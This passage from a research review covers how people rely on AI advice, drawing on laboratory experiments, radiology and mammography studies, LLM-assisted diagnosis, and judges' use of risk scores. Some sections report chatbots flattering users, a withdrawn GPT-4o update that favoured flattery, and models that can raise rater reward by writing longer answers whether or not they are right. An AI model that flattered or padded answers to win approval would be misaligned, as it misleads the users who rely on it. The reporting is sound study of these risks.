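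The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim, in a sample of about 120 claims from ten research answers. Two annotators working independently agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge is accurate enough to establish the large differences between models in the table, but probably not differences of two or three points.

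These results do not show whether rewards for guessing cause the errors, though another of Fan and colleagues' findings would fit that explanation. In a separate test with short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, but were more likely to make something up about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest, following Kalai and colleagues, that a model is more likely to guess when it has some chance of being right. But the invented titles may just have been easier for the models to recognise as unfamiliar. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train two versions of a model with different rewards for abstaining, as Wei and colleagues did with much smaller models, and give both the same questions.

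## Laboratory experiments on how people follow machine advice

An audit can measure how often a system is wrong, but a wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it. To find out when people act on wrong answers, experimenters give volunteers questions with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and compare how often the volunteers accept good and bad advice.

### Answer, advice and revision

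In the standard design, a person answers a question alone, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists had already used this procedure to study advice from other people. The first answer matters because someone whose final answer matches the machine's may have known it all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore define two measures that leave out every case in which the person and the machine agreed from the start:

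relative AI reliance = how often people switch, when they were wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = how often people hold firm, when they were right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a person and a machine each answer the same 100 two-option questions. Both are right on 58, only the person is right on 12, only the machine is right on 22, and both are wrong on 8. Alone, the person gets 70 right and the machine 80. They disagree on 34 questions. The table shows the results of different ways of handling these disagreements, assuming the person never changes an answer the machine shares.

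| What the person does when they disagree | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Switches 80% of the time, regardless of who is right | 80% | 20% | 78 |
| Switches in 80% of the 22 cases, holds firm in 60% of the 12 | 80% | 60% | 82.8 |
| Always sides with whoever is right | 100% | 100% | 92 |

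Someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong can't score above 80, however often they switch. To beat the machine, they have to switch more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If their relative AI reliance is 80%, they have to keep their own answer in more than about 37% of the 12 cases where the machine is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the program's verdict switched to right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and kept their own answer against wrong advice in 71.9%. They therefore switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost as readily as to right advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after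 it. The program was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers had picked reviews on which half its verdicts were wrong, so participants lost little by ignoring it.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people whose explanations only highlighted features of the case. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer less often than people who saw no explanation. A single rate of agreement with the machine would not separate the gain from the loss.

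Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for either measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they would rely on a system and how often they followed it. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. This fits Lee and See's view that trust is one of several influences on reliance.

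### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

The person in the example who switches 80% of the time, whether or not the advice is right, gets 78 right, compared with 70 alone and 80 for the machine. Doing worse than the machine suggests that they rely on it too little. But they accept wrong advice 9.6 times on average and reject right advice only 4.4 times, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to such contradictions because it mixes two problems: following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases.

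Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the machine when the two disagree. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the same two answers. This is fairer than expecting the person always to choose correctly, because the information on the screen may not show which answer is right.

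Suppose some visible feature of the questions divides the 34 disagreements into two groups, and the machine is right in 20 of the 24 cases in the first group but only 2 of the 10 in the second. A rational person would follow the machine in the first group and keep their own answers in the second, getting 58 + 20 + 8 = 86 answers right. No one could reliably reach 92 with this information.

The person who switches 80% of the time gets 78 right, 8 fewer than the rational person's 86. Guo and colleagues split this loss in two by calculating how well a rational person could do if forced to switch just as often, here in 27.2 of the 34 cases. That person would follow the machine in all 24 cases of the first group and in 3.2 of the second, and would get about 84.1 right. Switching too often therefore loses 86 − 84.1 = 1.9 correct answers, which they call reliance loss, and failing to tell the two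 groups apart loses 84.1 − 78 = 6.1, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by what a rational person could gain over the better of the person and the machine alone, which is 86 − 80 = 6 answers, giving 0.32 and 1.01.

The rational person switches in 24 of 34 disagreements, or 71%. If our person corrected their apparent over-reliance by cutting their switching from 80% to 71%, but still switched without regard to the case, their score would fall from 78 to about 77, because the machine is right in most of the disagreements.

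Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people working with the machine did better than either people or the machine alone. Guo and colleagues found that over- and under-reliance accounted for only a small part of the remaining loss.

### People and machines together

If people are often poor at telling good machine advice from bad, adding a person to an accurate machine should usually make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations.

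On average, people with machine help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied greatly depending on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

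Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the machine had the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People could have reached 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews by switching to the machine's answer in a random 78% of disagreements, but to do as well as they did on the birds, they must have recognised many of the machine's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This is plausible, because checking an answer takes much of the same knowledge and skill as producing it, but it also means that people are least able to judge advice on the questions where they most need it.

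The type of task also made a difference. In tasks that required a choice between set options, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In tasks such as writing or making images, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Neither explanations nor statements of the machine's confidence had a clear effect on average.

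Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, so it covers few experiments with chatbots. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn about the machine. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no correct answers shown afterwards. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave such feedback. In those, person and machine together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the papers differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that the pooled result understates what people could learn to do.

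### Aversion, appreciation and experience of errors

Older experiments seemed to disagree about whether people resist machine advice or welcome it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion". Volunteers who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation". People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

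The two results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of mistakes to consider. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. People might well prefer a machine's estimate to a stranger's, but still prefer their own to either.

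Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide evidence that experiencing errors affects people's reliance on chatbots too. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth tested how much this record affected participants' reliance on it.

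| | Relied on the assistant with a perfect record | Relied on the assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No correct answers shown | 38% | 48% |

People learned quickly when they received feedback. Without it, they relied on the two assistants about equally, so the 48% isn't evidence that they preferred the one that was wrong. Reliance generally started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, which is consistent with appreciation of algorithms at first and aversion later.

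However, the researchers had chosen questions that people find hard. A separate group of students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them spot the assistant's mistakes, and they might have done better on subjects they knew.

In another experiment, which included feedback, people relied on the chatbot 83% of the time and on another participant who argued for an assigned answer 65% of the time. People may have been responding to the chatbot's arguments rather than preferring machines as such, since conversations with it were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. Its arguments for true answers had only a limited advantage over those for false ones, and only when participants were already very confident.

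### What users infer from an answer

A chatbot usually explains its answer without giving a probability, so the user has to infer from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these inferences with the models' own estimates. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option or, for trivia, the probability it gave to its own answer being true, as in Kadavath and colleagues' work. In the two main experiments, 301 participants in total read the questions and the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

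People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations the models normally gave. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were, so those probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

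Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. If the raters whose feedback trains a model respond to length the same way, the model can raise its reward by writing more, whether or not it is right.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers from each level of model confidence, so the set included many questions the models were unsure about. The models got only 55%, 50% and 63% of these questions right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would naturally overestimate accuracy on this set. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length or the poor discrimination, since both concern differences between answers within the same set.

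### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when a chatbot gives wrong answers to puzzles they could solve themselves. Their 1,372 participants worked on versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

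In the first study, 359 people in a laboratory followed correct advice 92.7% of the time, according to The Psychology of People, and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Across all three studies, participants accepted wrong advice 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's judgement as their own. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator to assist their own reasoning. People who trusted AI more surrendered more, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyment of thinking. Time pressure and incentives changed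 how well people did overall, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy under both.

The acceptance rates alone can't show how much judgement people gave up, because someone who consults a chatbot may already be unsure and have no answer of their own to abandon. Accuracy is more informative. According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter's account of the study, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong. At least some participants who followed wrong advice would therefore have solved the puzzle without it.

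### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not done. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

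The researchers chose these questions so that the advice would be wrong. The details they asked about seldom appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. In one experiment, the researchers wrote the wrong replies in advance to rule out technical failures. In that experiment, 44% of responses were "I don't know" when participants had no access to AI, compared with 3% when they could ask it for advice.

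Two later experiments added payment. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without → with AI | Correct, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |

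Payment helped only partly. In Study 3, where participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, those with access to AI asked for advice 4.5 times out of six when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it was not. Payment also led them to give more right answers and say "I don't know" more often, but they still said it far less often, and were right less often, than people without AI. A final experiment displayed the advice automatically and produced similar results. Without payment, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% when advice was shown.

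Access to AI also raised confidence. In Study 2, when there was no payment, confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it, although those with AI answered correctly about a third as often.

People without AI also declined less often than they should have, and the chatbot made this much worse. The payments match the scoring rule with a penalty of L = 1, under which a guess is worth making only above 50% confidence. In the paid part of Study 2, participants without AI had an average confidence of 37.7 but declined only 21% of the questions.

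Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's greater willingness to answer can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because whether accepting advice is sensible depends on what a person can know about it beforehand, and participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot had usually been right about films would have had good reason to expect a right answer here. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. With those models, a user who answered more often would sometimes have gained.

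The experiments show that being given a plausible answer affects whether people answer at all. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer with or without access to AI advice, and those with access were far less likely to say they didn't know.

### Advisers who agree with the user

People also judge advice by whether they like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had participants read or receive advice about personal conflicts. Only some of the advice endorsed what the person had done. Participants who got the flattering advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated that advice as better, trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again.

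These conflicts have no established right answers, so the experiments measure persuasion and trust more than reliance on false claims. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, which concerned questions with right answers, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds. This is only a correlation, but it fits with Cheng and colleagues' result. Together, the two findings help explain how users' ratings could have favoured flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

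People want more than agreement, however. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants compared three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. A questionnaire had first measured each participant's values. One chatbot recommended the option that fitted those values but gave reasons that didn't. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third gave both a recommendation and reasons that fitted.

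When participants chose which chatbot to ask for advice, 40% picked the one that shared their values but recommended the option they had not favoured. This was the most popular choice, 8 percentage points ahead of the chatbot that shared their values and recommended the option they favoured. Perhaps people asking for advice want to hear the other side from someone who cares about the same things. The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots tasks to do. The share who wanted none of the chatbots rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting one act on their behalf. The tasks were imaginary and nobody bore the consequences of the advice, so these choices are weaker evidence about behaviour than the experiments with payment.

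### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of these experiments contain far more wrong advice than people normally meet, because participants have to see errors for the experimenters to learn how they handle them. If a system is wrong once in 50 questions, a participant who answers 30 of them may never see an error. But the high error rate also means that the average results are weak evidence of whether people are better off with a chatbot.

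Shaw and Nave's figures can be used to estimate what would happen with a different mix. If correct advice adds 25 points to a person's accuracy and wrong advice subtracts 15, access to a chatbot that is right with probability p changes accuracy by

25p − 15(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 21 points. The participants who seemed so gullible would be much better off using it, provided that they behaved the same way outside the laboratory.

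The rates at which people accept right and wrong advice are more useful for measuring how much people's own judgement adds. Suppose a chatbot gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and users accept 92.7% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. They will accept about 88 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Their checking lowers the error rate only slightly, from 5% of all the answers to 4.3% of those they accept, and they reject about 7 right answers to catch 1 wrong one.

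These acceptance rates vary a good deal between experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode about 40% of wrong advice, roughly twice the share in Shaw and Nave's studies. The rates may also differ in daily life, where people can look things up and may take more care over their own health than over a puzzle worth a few cents. But they may also become less careful after a chatbot has been right many times.

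A high rate of accepting wrong advice also doesn't prove that people reason badly. Hullman (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, introduces an argument made with Kale and Hartline that researchers can blame a loss on bias only if participants had enough information for a rational person to identify the best decision. Many experiments on machine advice don't meet this condition. For example, Jones and colleagues' participants who received no feedback had no direct evidence of whether the assistant had been right.

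Many chatbot users are in the same position. The person with a headache may never learn whether the chatbot's explanation was correct, so even many conversations give them little evidence of its accuracy on medical questions. They can see how it does on easier topics, such as recipes or well-known facts, where it is mostly right. If they then ask about a topic where it is much less reliable, the reply may sound just as confident. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants faced a similar change, without warning, when the questions turned to details that few people had written down.

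## Evidence from clinics, courts and everyday use

Volunteers in laboratory experiments often know little about the questions and lose a few cents at most by getting them wrong. Radiologists, doctors and judges have years of training, and their mistakes can harm someone's health or take away their freedom. In some studies the most experienced of them handle machine advice better, but experts also follow wrong advice, and many gain little from advice that is more accurate than their own judgement.

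### Radiologists and predictions better than their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with a machine's predictions, and some with both. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019. It uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each condition. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

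The CheXpert model had a discrimination of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's own estimate with the model's would have reached 0.88. Showing radiologists the model's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the model's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of the radiologists called the model inaccurate.

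The average of roughly zero hides gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the model was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident, and right, that nothing was there. Someone who reasoned perfectly could not do worse on average with more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes in reasoning that would produce this pattern. They described each radiologist's final belief as

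log(final odds) = b × log(LR) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The likelihood ratio (LR) is how common the model's score is among patients with the disease, divided by how common it is among patients without it. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses an LR that allows for what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists gave the model too little weight (b) compared with their own view (d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the model's score as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

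Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, reads the patient's history and puts the probability of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The model's score is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the score were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. But if the model is responding to the same shadow and its score adds nothing, the correct probability is still 10%. A radiologist who treats the score as independent but gives it half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by √9 = 3 and arrives at 25%, which is too high even though half weight counts as underweighting the model.

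Neglect alone could not cause this damage, because moving too little in the right direction never leaves someone worse off than having no advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs in response to machine recommendations, also finds automation neglect. The laboratory studies seem to conflict with this, since people in them accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Unlike the radiologists, though, those people often had no well-founded opinion of their own before they saw the advice.

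Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to assign each case according to the model's score. Most cases would go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, many more cases would go to them with the prediction. The calculation uses data from the experiment, and the study didn't test the policy in a hospital.

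Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the radiologists across 15 conditions and found that years of experience, specialising in the chest and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones either. They appeared to gain most when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship disappeared when they used separate cases. This is because a radiologist who happens to read a case badly without help will probably do better on a second reading, with or without a machine.

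What did matter was how wrong the model was. The table gives errors in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Error in the model's prediction | Change in the radiologists' average error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 lower |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 higher |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 higher |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 higher |
| Over 80 | 16.8 higher |

The first row covers 176,130 readings and the last only 371, so a small number of large errors offset a small benefit spread over many cases. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from these figures, because the cases a model gets badly wrong also differ from other cases in ways that affect the radiologist.

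Radiologists who use the same tool for years may learn when it fails. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an approved tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learnt that the tool was usually right, or begun checking its results less carefully, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

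The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' mortality did not change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool improved the workflow without harming patients. But mortality is a coarse measure, since missing a clot or diagnosing one that isn't there usually doesn't kill the patient. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

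### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far a wrong suggestion could mislead a specialist. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

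| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also overruled correct suggestions, misrating about a fifth of the images that came with one. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the figures don't show how they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the results can't be applied directly to practice.

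A pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues compared readers' performance with and without a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined the cases without the tool, then again six weeks later with its marks on the images. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

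On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool, compared with 21% alone. A reader can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but the tool does not draw attention to an unmarked cancer, and the reader may take the missing mark as a sign that the case is healthy.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. False findings from the AI cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias.

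### A screening trial with a fixed workflow

These studies contain far more machine errors than would occur in a screening programme. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an AI system under ordinary conditions and randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could also see the program's findings.

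In such a procedure, a single radiologist, reassured by a low score, might overlook a cancer. Many of those cancers would later become interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report the results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

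| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that the new procedure would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It met that test, but the trial did not establish that it led to fewer.

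Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later and been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

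Even so, nearly halving the reading work without a detectable downside is a much better result than the reader studies suggest. One likely reason is that the machine's score determined how many people looked at an image, without anyone having to judge whether the score was right. But the radiologists also saw the program's findings and could follow or reject them, so the trial can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the advice.

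In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the machine's result, and the machine acted as a third reader. If its score exceeded a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither radiologist had found anything. This did better than ordinary double reading. By contrast, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies on three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement when radiologists read with a machine's help.

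A fixed rule also depends on the software staying the same. Transpara 1.7, the version used in the MASAI trial, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by Norwegian screening, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the update would reduce the share of these cancers whose scans only one radiologist reads from about 13% to 6.5%. The update helps here, but the trial's results are for the older version.

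### Doctors and patients with chatbots

A language model gives advice in prose, on almost any question, so no one can attach a rule to a score as the Swedish programme did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could take the place of a rule. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

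Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases it concerned, it lowered accuracy on those by about 29 percentage points. That is a serious effect on people who had just learnt to look out for such errors, though it also means the doctors often resisted them. The trial doesn't show how either group compares with doctors working without advice, because both groups received it.

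An earlier American trial does make that comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, no clear difference. GPT-4 on its own, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Like the radiologists, the doctors gained little from access to a system more accurate than they were.

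In theory, members of the public have even more to gain. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

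| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Records of their conversations show that users often left out details the models needed, and that the models' replies included a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Users also failed to pick out the right suggestion about half the time, often because it was one of several.

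In one case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, which causes a sudden, severe headache. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A person with a headache can therefore get bad advice from a model that would pass an examination on the same illness. Over-reliance explains only part of this, since many users would have done better if they had paid more attention to what the chatbot wrote. Newer models may ask better questions, but written medical tests don't measure this.

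### Detection rates after endoscopists used AI

People who use a tool every day may lose skill at working without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported a comparison of colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI.

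Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the AI tool had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centres introduced AI, because they also performed 734 with its help. The heavier workload may have left the doctors tired or hurried.

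The examinations with AI give this objection some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the earlier 28.4%. If doctors had only become worse at working without the tool, we would not expect detection with it to be below the old rate. But the three-point gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that workload was the cause.

The Decoder notes that the study covered one AI system and 19 highly experienced doctors. The study provides little evidence about beginners, who may never learn a skill if the machine does the task for them. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for some months, then compare how both groups perform without it.

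### Judges and risk scores

Audits of risk scores test whether the scores are accurate and fair, but a score can affect defendants only through a judge, who may ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

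Part of the reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the score counts youth as a risk, but judges tend to treat it as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame. A judge who releases a high-scoring 19-year-old may accept the forecast completely and still think the sentence it points to is unjust. By the standard of the laboratory experiments, that judge is under-relying on good advice. Benk and Sokol have such cases in mind when they object to judging trust by accuracy alone.

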